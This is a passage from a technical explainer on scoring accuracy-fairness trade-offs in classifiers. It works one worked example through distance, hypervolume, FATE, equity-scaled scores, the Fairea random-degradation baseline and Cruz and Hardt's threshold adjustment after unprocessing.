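In the running example, we can treat the ordinary model, the quarter cut and the full equalised odds rule as points on one method's curve. The curve stays at a fairness of 1 up to an accuracy of 0.767, since a developer can always make a model less accurate. It then falls to 0.95 at 0.783 and to 0.80 at 0.82. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.815. More than nine-tenths of this area comes from accuracies below 0.767, at which nobody would want to use a model.

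The partial area deals with this by counting only part of the curve. Han and colleagues illustrate it with a minimum accuracy of 0.49, a minimum fairness and a maximum distance. If the organisation in the example required an accuracy of at least 0.80, the partial area between 0.80 and 0.82 would be 0.0168 out of a possible 0.0200. This is much closer to what an organisation needs to know, but it again requires choosing a limit. When two methods' curves cross, that choice can change which method scores higher, so the limit needs to be based on the application and not on the results.

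### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, a similar measure from research on optimising several goals at once, is the area covered together by rectangles drawn from each model on the front to a fixed reference point that represents a bad outcome. With the reference point at zero accuracy and zero fairness, a single model's hypervolume is its accuracy times its fairness. The ordinary model scores 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656. The three-model curve above scores 0.812, slightly less than before because the rectangles leave out the corners under the straight lines.

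Saini and colleagues use hypervolume because it is higher for fronts that cover a wider range of trade-offs or lie closer to the best possible front, and because a front that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. They used it to compare three ways of weighting the training data: equal weights, reweighing, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many random attempts. They ran each method on 11 datasets, 20 times, with 1,000 random forest models per run.

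The evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the axes were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when a weighted difference in false negative rates replaced demographic parity. With AUC in place of accuracy, the counts were seven for demographic parity and five for the difference in false negative rates. Saini and colleagues built each front from test results, so some of the hypervolume comes from models that did well on the test data by chance. This affects all three approaches, though perhaps not equally.

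The choice of reference point can change which method has the higher hypervolume. Suppose a useful method offers the ordinary model and another with an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of 0.05. Its hypervolume is 0.778. A rival "method" that offers only the ordinary model and "always no" scores higher, at 0.786, because "always no" has perfect fairness and so adds a full-height rectangle up to an accuracy of 0.65. If we move the reference point to an accuracy of 0.65, the useful method scores 0.160 and the rival scores 0.136, the same as the ordinary model alone.

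Papers use different reference points. Saini and colleagues place it at an error of 1 and a gap of 1, as in the calculation above. d'Alosio and Moussa use the worst value that any compared method reached on each metric, plus 0.5, so adding a poor method to the comparison can change every other method's score. Moving the point to a higher error also gives extra credit for the smallest gap on the front, and no model has a smaller gap than "always no".

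### Fairness gained against accuracy lost

Another family of scores compares a debiased model with the ordinary one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, propose the Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency, or FATE:

FATE = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / baseline accuracy − λ × (gap − baseline gap) / baseline gap.

The score subtracts the relative loss in accuracy from the relative reduction in the fairness gap, although its description as an improvement "over" a drop suggests a ratio. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1. The ordinary model scores 0 by definition. The full equalised odds rule loses 6.4% of the baseline accuracy and removes the whole gap, so it scores 1 − 0.064 = 0.936.

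FairAdaBN classifies skin disease from photographs, using separate normalisation steps for light-skinned and dark-skinned patients inside a shared network. On the Fitzpatrick-17k images, it had the highest FATE of the six debiasing methods on all three fairness metrics that Xu and colleagues tried. For the gap in true negative rates, its FATE was 0.49, more than double that of the next best method. But it also had the lowest accuracy, 84.72% compared with 87.53% for the ordinary model.

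The published scores imply that this gap was only about 1.00 percentage point for the ordinary model, and FairAdaBN reduced it to 0.48. FATE counts this as a 52% improvement, which outweighs a 3.2% relative loss of accuracy. With FATE, removing one point of this gap could offset a loss of about 88 points of accuracy. A small baseline gap also makes the score unstable. When Xu and colleagues doubled the weight on their fairness loss, the gap was 1.10 points and FATE fell from 0.49 to −0.13. They sensibly advise readers to use FATE together with the separate performance and fairness metrics.

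Later papers calculate FATE with different metrics or baselines, so its values can't be compared across papers. *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Kong, 2024) allows precision, recall or the F1-score (a combination of the two) to replace accuracy. In that paper, FairAdaBN scores between 0.04 and 0.06 on Fitzpatrick-17k, with a different network as the baseline. *FairREAD* (2024) has a version based on the AUC and the AUC gap.

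### Equity-scaled performance

Medical imaging researchers often report an equity-scaled score. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, introduced it because a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone can look fair on the usual gap metrics. They divide overall performance by a penalty:

equity-scaled performance = overall performance / (1 + Δ),

where Δ adds up the absolute differences between overall performance and each group's performance. In the running example, the accuracies are 0.82 overall, 0.80 in A and 0.84 in B, so Δ is 0.04 and the equity-scaled accuracy is 0.788.

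The score penalises differences in accuracy or AUC between groups, whereas equalised odds concerns differences in error rates. In the original paper, Luo and colleagues tested ten models for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in Asian, Black and White patients. Their own method, fair identity normalisation, had the highest equity-scaled AUC, 81.0 against 77.4 for the same network without normalisation. It also had the largest equalised odds gap of the ten, at 15.2 points against 13.9. An evaluator concerned with error rates would have needed a reason other than this score to choose it.

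The name also refers to several formulas. *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation across groups, and *Fair Distillation* (2024) uses the average difference. Luo and colleagues' method had AUCs of 86.1 overall and 88.0, 82.2 and 86.3 in the three groups. With these values, the sum gives a score of about 81, and the other two versions give about 84. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) prints the formula with a minus sign in the denominator, which would reward disparity. Its reported values match the plus sign, so the minus sign appears to be a misprint.

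Recent papers still use equity-scaled AUC. *FairEnc* (2026) reports it for glaucoma detection alongside the equalised odds gap, so readers can see when the two disagree. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) extends the score to systems that pass some patients to a clinician. It plots equity-scaled AUC against the share of cases the AI handles alone and reports the area under that curve.

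### Different scores, different winners

The table shows four of these scores for single models from the running example. The best value in each row is in bold. Higher is better for every score except the distance.

| Score | Ordinary model | Full equalised odds rule | A's acceptances cut by a quarter | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the optimum | 0.269 | 0.233 | **0.223** | 0.350 |
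| Hypervolume | 0.656 | **0.767** | 0.743 | 0.650 |
| FATE | 0 | **0.936** | 0.704 | 0.793 |
| Equity-scaled accuracy | **0.788** | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.500 |

The four scores pick three different winners from the same predictions. FATE also fails the test on useless classifiers, since "always no" scores much higher than the ordinary model and even beats the quarter cut. When λ is 1 and a classifier has no gap, the formula reduces to the classifier's accuracy divided by the baseline accuracy. This ratio can't be negative, so any classifier with equal error rates scores at least as high as the ordinary model, which scores 0. Even a classifier that is wrong about every person would tie with the ordinary model.

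The other three scores rank "always no" last here because it wrongly rejects the 35% of applicants who are qualified. If the ordinary model's error rates stayed the same but only 15% of group A and 5% of group B were qualified, its accuracy would be 0.8425 and its larger gap would still be 0.20. "Always no" would have an accuracy of 0.90.

The fix is to replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. The ordinary model has an overall TPR of 0.75 and a true negative rate of 0.853, so its balanced accuracy is 0.80. Every trivial classifier gets 0.50, however rare the positive class is.

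| Score | Ordinary model, accuracy | Always no, accuracy | Ordinary model, balanced accuracy | Always no, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the optimum (lower is better) | 0.255 | 0.100 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Hypervolume | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| FATE | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Equity-scaled performance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With ordinary accuracy, "always no" wins on all four scores. With balanced accuracy, the order reverses on every score except FATE, where the useless classifier still wins. Lowering λ could prevent this, but only below about 0.38 in this case, and the right value changes with the data.

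Even with balanced accuracy, the distance can rank a weak model below a coin flip when the model's decisions carry some information. A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 and a gap above 0.30 has a distance of more than 0.50, which is worse than a coin flip's distance of 0.50. The AUC isn't a safe replacement either, because it ignores the cut-off, and the performance axis should use decisions if the fairness axis does.

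### What a point of fairness is worth

The scores disagree because they weigh accuracy against fairness differently. For each score, we can start from the ordinary model and calculate how much lost accuracy a small reduction in the gap would offset.

| Score | Points of accuracy that offset one point of gap |
|---|---|
| Distance to the optimum | 1.1 |
| Hypervolume of a single model | 1.0 |
| FATE, with λ = 1 | 4.1 |
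| Equity-scaled accuracy | 0.8, for the gap in accuracy only |

One point of accuracy is 20 of the 2,000 applicants. Under FATE, a developer could make 82 more wrong decisions for each point removed from the gap and keep the same score. Under the distance, the figure is about 22, but it changes as the gap shrinks, because the trade-off rate equals the gap divided by the error rate. Once the gap is down to 0.05, as after the quarter cut, removing another point makes up for a loss of only 0.23 points of accuracy, which is why the distance score is best before the full equalised odds rule is reached.

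None of these scores bases its trade-off between performance and fairness on the consequences of the decisions. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan equally, but a hospital deciding how much inequality in missed cancers to accept to avoid a few more of either error has to consider the effects on patients. Han and colleagues concede that their distance assumes no preference between performance and fairness, and point to weighted versions for people who have one. But weighting the two equally is itself a preference, and its meaning depends on the units used for each.

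Rescaling the fairness axis can change which method ranks first by distance. Han and colleagues recommend putting performance and fairness on similar scales before calculating a distance. One natural way is to express each gap as a share of the ordinary model's gap of 0.20. The quarter cut's gap then becomes 0.25 and its distance rises from 0.223 to 0.331, while the full equalised odds rule stays at 0.233 and takes first place. Stretching the fairness axis by any factor above about 1.7 has the same effect. Stretching doesn't change a ranking by area if the reference point moves with the axis, because every method's area is multiplied equally. Replacing a gap with a ratio can change that ranking, because it rescales the axis unevenly. FATE doesn't depend on the units of the gap, but the performance loss that offsets a given fairness gain in its score depends on the baseline model.

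Some recent work avoids a single score. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes each front with several indicators in a table and a plot, which keeps disagreements between them visible even when there are too many metrics to draw the front itself. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have users choose a ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss before training, then train a model to match it. This makes the choice explicit, though few people would know what ratio they want.

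*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) sets two conditions, one on the change in AUC and one on the change in the AUC gap between groups, with a tolerance of 0.02. A model has to meet both, so a large gain in fairness can't make up for a large loss of performance. The same approach works for equalised odds with balanced accuracy and the larger gap. The organisation in the example could first limit the loss of balanced accuracy to three points, then choose the method with the smallest gap within that limit. It would have to justify the limit, but it wouldn't need to decide how many points of accuracy a point of fairness is worth.

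## Comparing methods with randomly degraded copies of the original model

A combined score requires deciding how much accuracy a point of fairness is worth. Before deciding that, an evaluator can check whether a debiasing method does better than randomly degrading the original model. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this check into a benchmark that software engineering researchers still use.

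### Building the line

The evaluator takes the original model's predictions on the test data, picks 10% of them at random and overwrites them with the most common label, which is "no" in the running example because most applicants are unqualified. The evaluator repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, plots each copy's performance against its gap, and joins the points. A debiasing method counts as an improvement only if it beats this line.

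| Share overwritten | Accuracy | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0.820 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.786 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.752 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.718 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.684 | 0.04 |
| 100% ("always no") | 0.650 | 0 |

These are averages over many random draws. Overwriting a share s of the predictions shrinks the gap by the factor 1 − s, as an earlier section showed, and moves accuracy the same fraction of the way towards that of "always no". The points therefore lie on a straight line:

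accuracy = 0.65 + 0.85 × gap.

When performance is measured by accuracy, the baseline is a straight line, so its two endpoints are enough to draw it. Measures such as the F1-score give a curve, and drawing it also requires the copies in between.

The original model and the line divide the plot into five regions.

| Region | Performance | Gap | Example (accuracy, gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher than the original | Smaller | 0.83, 0.15 |
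| Good | Lower, but above the line | Smaller | 0.76, 0.08 |
| Bad (or "poor") | Lower, and below the line | Smaller | 0.70, 0.08 |
| Inverted | Higher | Larger | 0.83, 0.25 |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Larger | 0.80, 0.25 |

At a gap of 0.08, the line gives an accuracy of 0.718. A method with the same gap and an accuracy of 0.76 makes 84 more correct decisions about the 2,000 applicants than random overwriting would, while one with an accuracy of 0.70 makes 36 fewer. The organisation would therefore do better to use random overwriting than the second method.

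Fairea also measures the quality of trade-offs in the good region. The evaluator draws one vertical and one horizontal segment from the method's point to the line and calculates the area of the triangle they form with the line. A larger area means a better trade-off. For the method with an accuracy of 0.76, the vertical segment is 0.042 long. A degraded copy with the same accuracy would have a gap of 0.129, so the horizontal segment is 0.049 long and the triangle's area is about 0.001.

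When the line is straight, all these triangles have the same shape, so ranking methods by area gives the same order as ranking them by height above the line, or in the example by accuracy − 0.85 × gap. The area is therefore another combined score, in which reducing the gap by one point makes up for losing 0.85 points of accuracy. This exchange rate is the original model's accuracy advantage over "always no" divided by its gap. If the original model had the same accuracy but a gap of only 0.02, the rate would be 8.5, even though wrong decisions would have the same consequences.

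### What the first studies found

Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied debiasing methods, which performed poorly in 49% of cases. In 34% of cases, the method reduced accuracy and increased bias, so keeping the original model would have been better. In another 15%, the method gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and bias than randomly degrading the original model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later ran a larger study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. It covered 17 methods, counting versions with different fairness targets separately, and eight tasks drawn from five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care. The original models were logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and four neural networks. Chen and colleagues ran nearly every method 50 times on each combination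 of task and model, with a new split of the data each time.

Chen and colleagues began with 11 performance metrics and four fairness metrics, but Fairea doesn't work with all of them. Recall for the most common class rises as more predictions change to that class. The difference in overall error rates between groups can also rise, as the accuracy gap did in the earlier tests on useless classifiers. They kept five performance metrics and three fairness metrics, which gave 15 pairs.

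Across all methods, 25% of cases were lose-lose. Reweighing beat the line most often, with 27% of its cases in the win-win region and 50% in the good region. A version of calibrated equalised odds, a post-processing method, beat the line in only 13% of cases and was lose-lose in 68%. The fairness target also mattered. Reject option classification changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When it targeted demographic parity, it was lose-lose in 1.3% of cases scored on demographic parity and accuracy, but in 22.6% of those scored on average odds and accuracy.

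Some of these shares reflect chance. Chen and colleagues counted every run as a separate case and compared it with an average over 50 original models. If accuracy and the gap vary independently from run to run, a method that changed nothing would beat both averages in roughly a quarter of its runs. Reweighing achieved win-wins in 27% of cases, which is hardly more than that, but 77% of its cases were above the line, which is harder to attribute to chance.

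Reweighing often beats the line, but it usually isn't the best method. When Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by region and then by area, reweighing came first in only 13% of scenarios. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for performance and fairness together, came first most often, but in only 30%.

### Later uses

Researchers have since used Fairea mainly to support new methods. In *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023) first applied six existing methods to 16 models from the data science site Kaggle, using accuracy and four fairness metrics. On average, 13% of cases were win-win, 41% good, 7% inverted, 28% bad and 11% lose-lose. Results varied widely between datasets. Equalised odds post-processing was good in every case on the Adult income data and bad in every case on the Bank marketing data.

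Results for the same method and dataset also differ between studies. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* that the disparate impact remover, which edits people's features before training, was win-win in 100% of cases on the Bank data. Nguyen and colleagues found that it was never win-win on that dataset and was good in only 18% of cases. The two teams used different models, metrics and versions of the data, so these percentages depend on the experimental setup as much as on the method.

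In each of three papers, the new method came out ahead of its rivals:

| Study | Measure | New method | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Cases above the line | 60 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of win-wins | 54.8% | 33.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Share above the line | 79.9% | 76.7% |

The last row comes from *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Its method changes some people's recorded group in the training data to weaken the link between group and label. MirrorFair, the strongest method in the zero-sum study described earlier, was the best of the methods it was compared with.

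All three new methods optimise some of the measures that Fairea then uses to score them. The method of Nguyen and colleagues does this most directly, because its search minimises a weighted sum of bias and error, starting from the weight at which the original model and "always no" tie. In the running example, that weight gives the same exchange rate as the area, 0.85. Optimising for the benchmark gives a method an advantage over rivals with other targets. The advantage seems small for Xiao and colleagues, because a simpler version of their method, with a fixed formula and no search, still beat the line in 79.2% of cases.

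Their lead of about three points is also less secure than it would be if the 15 pairs of metrics were independent. In Chen and colleagues' data, changes in the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference had a rank correlation of 0.91. Xiao and colleagues define average odds with signed differences, which can cancel each other out. Zhang and colleagues' method reached its 54.8% of win-wins when its training reward included separate gaps in false positive and false negative rates, and at most 40.0% when the reward included only conventional fairness metrics.

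### When random damage looks like an improvement

Fairea assumes that overwriting predictions makes a model worse, but this can fail when positives are rare and performance is measured by plain accuracy. Suppose, as in the previous section, that only 15% of group A and 5% of group B are qualified and the original model keeps its error rates.

| Share overwritten with "no" | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Larger gap |
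|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.871 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every degraded copy is now more accurate than the original and has a smaller gap, so all of them count as win-wins. A debiasing method with an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.05 would also count as a win-win, even though random overwriting reaches an accuracy of 0.886 at the same gap, because the win-win region is defined only by comparison with the original model.

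Trained models are sometimes less accurate than always giving the same answer. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), which isn't about fairness, tested models that predict people's temperature preferences. On one dataset, always predicting the most common class scored higher than every cohort model on micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label.

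More often the original model is slightly more accurate than a constant answer, which makes the line nearly flat. On one of Xiao and colleagues' medical survey datasets, the original models were about 86% accurate and the most common label applied to 82.8% of people. A method that closed the whole gap but lost four points of accuracy would land in the bad region, even if it identified many more people who need care. This may help explain why equalised odds post-processing did so badly on the Bank data, where most clients say no and Nguyen and colleagues measured performance only by accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found the worst trade-offs on the Bank data, which they attribute to its imbalance.

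Some debiasing methods end up close to "always no". *Reranking individuals* (2024) reports that one method selected only 0.5% of people on the Adult data, where 23.9% had a high income. Its accuracy must have been within half a percentage point of the 76.1% that "always no" would get, whoever it selected. Changing a few decisions could move such a method from one side of the line to the other.

### Choosing the label and the performance measure

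When accuracy is the performance measure, the line depends on which label is used for overwriting. maxhort's GitHub repository for *Fairea* includes results for overwriting with 0, with 1 and with random labels. In the original running example, at a gap of 0.08, the line is at an accuracy of 0.718 for overwriting with "no", 0.628 for a coin flip and 0.538 for "yes". The method with an accuracy of 0.70 is bad by the first line and good by the other two. Evaluators who use accuracy should overwrite with the most common label, because it gives the highest line and therefore the strictest test.

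With balanced accuracy, all three labels give the same line, because every trivial classifier scores 0.50. In the running example the line runs from 0.80 down to 0.50 and stands at 0.62 at a gap of 0.08. It also slopes the right way however rare the positive class is, provided that the original model does better than chance. Chen and colleagues include this measure under the name macro-recall. They report that 59% of cases beat the line when they paired it with demographic parity, against 42% for accuracy with average odds. (They also give the difference as 12 points, so one of these numbers must be wrong.)

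The Matthews correlation coefficient and macro-precision, two of their other metrics, need more care because both involve dividing by the number of positive predictions, which is zero for "always no". The endpoint of the line then depends on what the software returns for 0/0.

### Why beating the line is only a minimum

Random overwriting ignores both the person's group and the model's scores, so it is an inefficient way to close a gap. Randomly rejecting a quarter of the people the model accepted from group A also degrades the model, but it targets one group and leaves a gap of 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.783, nine points above the line. Fairea would classify this as a good trade-off and give it a larger area than the method at 0.76, although it is pure levelling down.

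The equalised odds rule in the first section, which has no gap and an accuracy of 0.767, provides a tougher baseline. Suppose the organisation applies that rule to a random 60% of applicants and the original model to the rest. The gap is again 0.08, and accuracy is 0.788. The method that reached 0.76 at this gap is four points more accurate than Fairea's line but almost three points less accurate than this mixture, which needs only the original decision, the applicant's group and random choices. The comparison is fair only to methods that are also allowed to use the applicant's group when making decisions. If the law or missing data prevents this, the organisation can't use the tougher baseline either.

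## Giving every method the same base model and the same permitted gap

Researchers usually treat Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds rule as the baseline a new debiasing method has to beat. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identify two errors in these comparisons, which are comparing methods built on base models of different quality and comparing classifiers with different slack (the gap a method is permitted to leave). The rule normally closes the gap completely, while most of its rivals leave part of it open. After correcting both errors, Cruz and Hardt found no method that beat taking the most accurate model available and adjusting its cut-off for each group.

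Both corrections need the models' scores as well as their decisions. Suppose the ordinary model in the running example sorts applicants into three score bands and accepts those in the high and middle bands. A rival developer has used a debiasing method to train a different model, also with three bands. The table shows how many people each model puts in each band.

| Model and band | Qualified, A | Unqualified, A | Qualified, B | Unqualified, B |
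|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high | 250 | 25 | 100 | 64 |
| Ordinary, middle | 150 | 75 | 20 | 16 |
| Ordinary, low | 100 | 400 | 80 | 720 |
| Rival, high | 300 | 30 | 100 | 48 |
| Rival, middle | 120 | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| Rival, low | 80 | 410 | 70 | 728 |

The rival accepts the high and middle bands in group B but only the high band in group A. Its TPRs are 0.60 in A and 0.65 in B, and its FPRs are 0.06 in A and 0.09 in B. The larger gap is the TPR gap of 0.05, and accuracy is 0.814.

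### A separate cut-off for each group

Each possible cut-off gives a group one FPR and one TPR. Plotting and joining these pairs produces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An organisation can also reach any point on the straight line between two plotted points by choosing at random between their cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues show that exact equalised odds requires a point on or under every group's curve. The best such point is on whichever curve is lowest there, so the group for which the model predicts worst limits the result for everyone.

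For the ordinary model, the best point is a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.10, which group B already has. Group A reaches it if the organisation accepts the high band and a random third of the middle band. The organisation then accepts 300 of group A's 500 qualified people (250 from the high band and 50 from the middle) and 50 of its 500 unqualified people (25 from each band). The gap is zero and accuracy is 0.795.

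The rule in the first section, which used only the model's yes or no, reached 0.767. Scores help because the organisation can take all its rejections in group A from the middle band, where a third of people are unqualified, rather than the high band, where only 9% are. However, this is pure levelling down, which a comparison by accuracy and gap, like Cruz and Hardt's, can't show.

### Matching the slack

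Comparing the adjusted model with the rival at this point would be the slack error, because the rival is 1.9 points more accurate but leaves a gap of 0.05, while the adjusted model leaves none. Cruz and Hardt say this error is common because of the available software. A simple search finds the best rule for exact equality, but the relaxed problem is harder, and popular packages didn't include a solution for it.

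They supply one as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For each group, the programme picks a point on or under the group's ROC curve. It minimises the expected loss while keeping any two groups' points within the slack r of each other in both TPR and FPR. In the running example, a larger slack lets the organisation accept more of group A's middle band.

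| Slack | Share of A's middle band accepted | TPR in A | FPR in A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.795 |
| 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.801 |
| 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.808 |
| 0.20 | All | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.820 |

One model therefore gives a performance–fairness curve without retraining. At a slack of 0.05, the rival's lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.3.

### Unprocessing

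The remaining lead might come from a better way of reducing the gap or from a better base model. To find out, Cruz and Hardt use a step they call unprocessing, in which they take the debiased model's scores and choose each group's cut-off again to maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap. This measures how accurate the underlying model is without the fairness constraint.

For the rival, this means also accepting group A's middle band. Its accuracy rises to 0.844, compared with 0.820 for the ordinary model, so the rival started with much better scores. We can then adjust the rival's cut-offs back to a slack of 0.05 by accepting five in every twelve people from A's middle band.

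| Classifier | Larger gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.20 | 0.820 |
| Ordinary model, adjusted to a slack of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.801 |
| Rival, as its developer delivered it | 0.05 | 0.814 |
| Rival, unprocessed | 0.19 | 0.844 |
| Rival, unprocessed and adjusted to a slack of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.827 |

The rival's scores gave it the lead over the adjusted ordinary model. When both approaches use those scores, adjusting the thresholds is 1.3 points more accurate than using the rival's own thresholds.

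Unprocessing leaves the ordinary model as it was, because its cut-offs already maximise accuracy in each group. Cruz and Hardt explain why this is typical. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% are qualified in every group. Accepting someone with score t then has an expected cost of (1 − t) times the cost of a false positive, and rejecting them costs t times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

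t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative),

which doesn't depend on the group. If both errors cost the same, the best cut-off is 0.5 for everyone.

### The study of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested threshold adjustment on five prediction tasks from a large US census survey: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. These datasets have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. The protected attribute was race, with four groups, and they repeated all five tasks with only the two largest. An eleventh test used a sixth dataset, a medical survey of about 49,000 people.

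Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting machines (GBMs), which add up many small decision trees. They also combined these with five debiasing methods, two that change the training data and three that constrain the training. Not every combination is possible, so there were 16 pairings, plus the four standard models on their own, for a total of 20 algorithms. They trained each algorithm with 50 randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models for each of the 11 tests.

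For each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its cut-offs to meet a series of permitted gaps, spaced 0.01 apart, and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data. In every test and at every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

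The debiasing methods still produced the most accurate model on three of the five main tasks. Two of these models were GBMs trained on data from which a method had removed correlations with race, and the third was a GBM trained under a fairness constraint. The methods had produced better scores, which threshold adjustment then used. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since one of the constrained methods took about ten times as long to train as a plain GBM.

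Two further checks make it less likely that the adjusted model won because it was the best of 1,000, while each rival algorithm had only 50 attempts. Cruz and Hardt restricted the comparison to GBMs and got the same result. On the income data, they also compared models in pairs, adjusting the cut-offs of both, and the model with the higher unprocessed accuracy stayed ahead at every slack.

Despite the study's 11,000 models, its evidence is fairly narrow. Ten of the 11 tests use the same survey, and the eleventh has such wide confidence intervals that matching the rival methods there is a weak result. The two methods that change the data don't use error rates, so their poor performance on equalised odds isn't surprising. With two groups, the most accurate models for predicting moves and employment had gaps below 0.01 before any adjustment, so there was almost nothing to correct. The strongest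 part of the study is the four-group comparison with the constrained methods, which do target error rates.

Later work on other fairness criteria supports the same conclusion. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compares the best possible decision rules for a given set of predictions with an algorithm that trains for accuracy and fairness together. The decision rules were clearly better on accuracy and disparate impact, a measure based on selection rates. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves a similar result for predicting quantities under demographic parity. It concludes that practitioners can focus on improving ordinary regression and adjust its output afterwards.

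### Why good scores are enough

Cruz and Hardt say their result is unsurprising because the 2016 paper on equalised odds had already proved something close to it. The proof starts from the Bayes-optimal score, the true probability that a person with given features and group is qualified.

We can imitate any classifier that satisfies equalised odds, however complicated, using only Bayes-optimal scores and groups. For each applicant, we pick another person at random with the same score and group, and give the applicant the decision that the classifier would give that person. Within a group, everyone with the same score is equally likely to be qualified, whatever their other features, so the imitation has the same error rates in every group as the original. No classifier can therefore beat the best one that uses only the score and the group. Because the imitation also has the same gap as the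 original, this holds however large the permitted gap is.

Real scores are only approximations, and Hardt and colleagues bound the cost of this for exact equalised odds:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalised odds + 2√2 × d.

To find d, we take each combination of group and label and compare the share of people above each cut-off under the real score with the share under the Bayes-optimal score. The largest difference is d. If d is 0.01 and every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, threshold adjustment lowers accuracy by at most about 2.8 points. GBMs trained on a million rows of tabular data probably come close to the Bayes-optimal score, which would explain the results on the census tasks.

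### Where threshold adjustment fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which adjusting a trained classifier's decisions fails badly. Half the people are qualified. A person's group matches their label 95% of the time, and one other feature, such as a test result, matches it 90% of the time. (These values come from one choice of the parameter in the paper's general formula.) The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the test and accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, with an error rate of 5%. A rule that adjusts this classifier's decisions knows only each person's group, so it can satisfy equalised odds only by giving both groups the same chance of acceptance, which results in an error rate of 50%. A classifier that used only the test would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 10%.

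The failure depends on training the model to output only yes or no. A model trained to estimate probabilities would use the test. It would score people in the mostly qualified group about 0.99 if they passed and 0.68 if they failed, and people in the other group about 0.32 and 0.01. Cut-offs of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would then reproduce the test exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues show that even probability estimates fail if the model is too simple, for example if it can use only one feature and training selects group membership.

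Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove a more general result. Post-processing that uses only the yes-or-no decision and the group can never beat a method that enforces equalised odds during training with all the features, and it may do worse, because it in effect solves the same problem with extra constraints. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's findings, because their method uses scores, which keep much of the information that a yes-or-no decision loses. The theorem also compares the best classifier that each approach could produce in principle, which a real training algorithm may not find.

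Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by training with an approximate fairness constraint and then correcting the remaining gap. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested such a combination on Brazilian exam data and US income data. Training continued under a fairness method until the gap fell below a set level, and post-processing then reduced it further. The combination was occasionally slightly better than either approach alone, but its results usually fell between the two. Cruz and Hardt found no real dataset on which the counterexamples applied, although they expect that scores may be further from optimal on small datasets.

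### When the organisation can't use the group

Threshold adjustment, like the tougher baseline in the previous section, requires each applicant's group at decision time. Many methods that act during training don't, so an organisation without this information may have to choose one of those methods.

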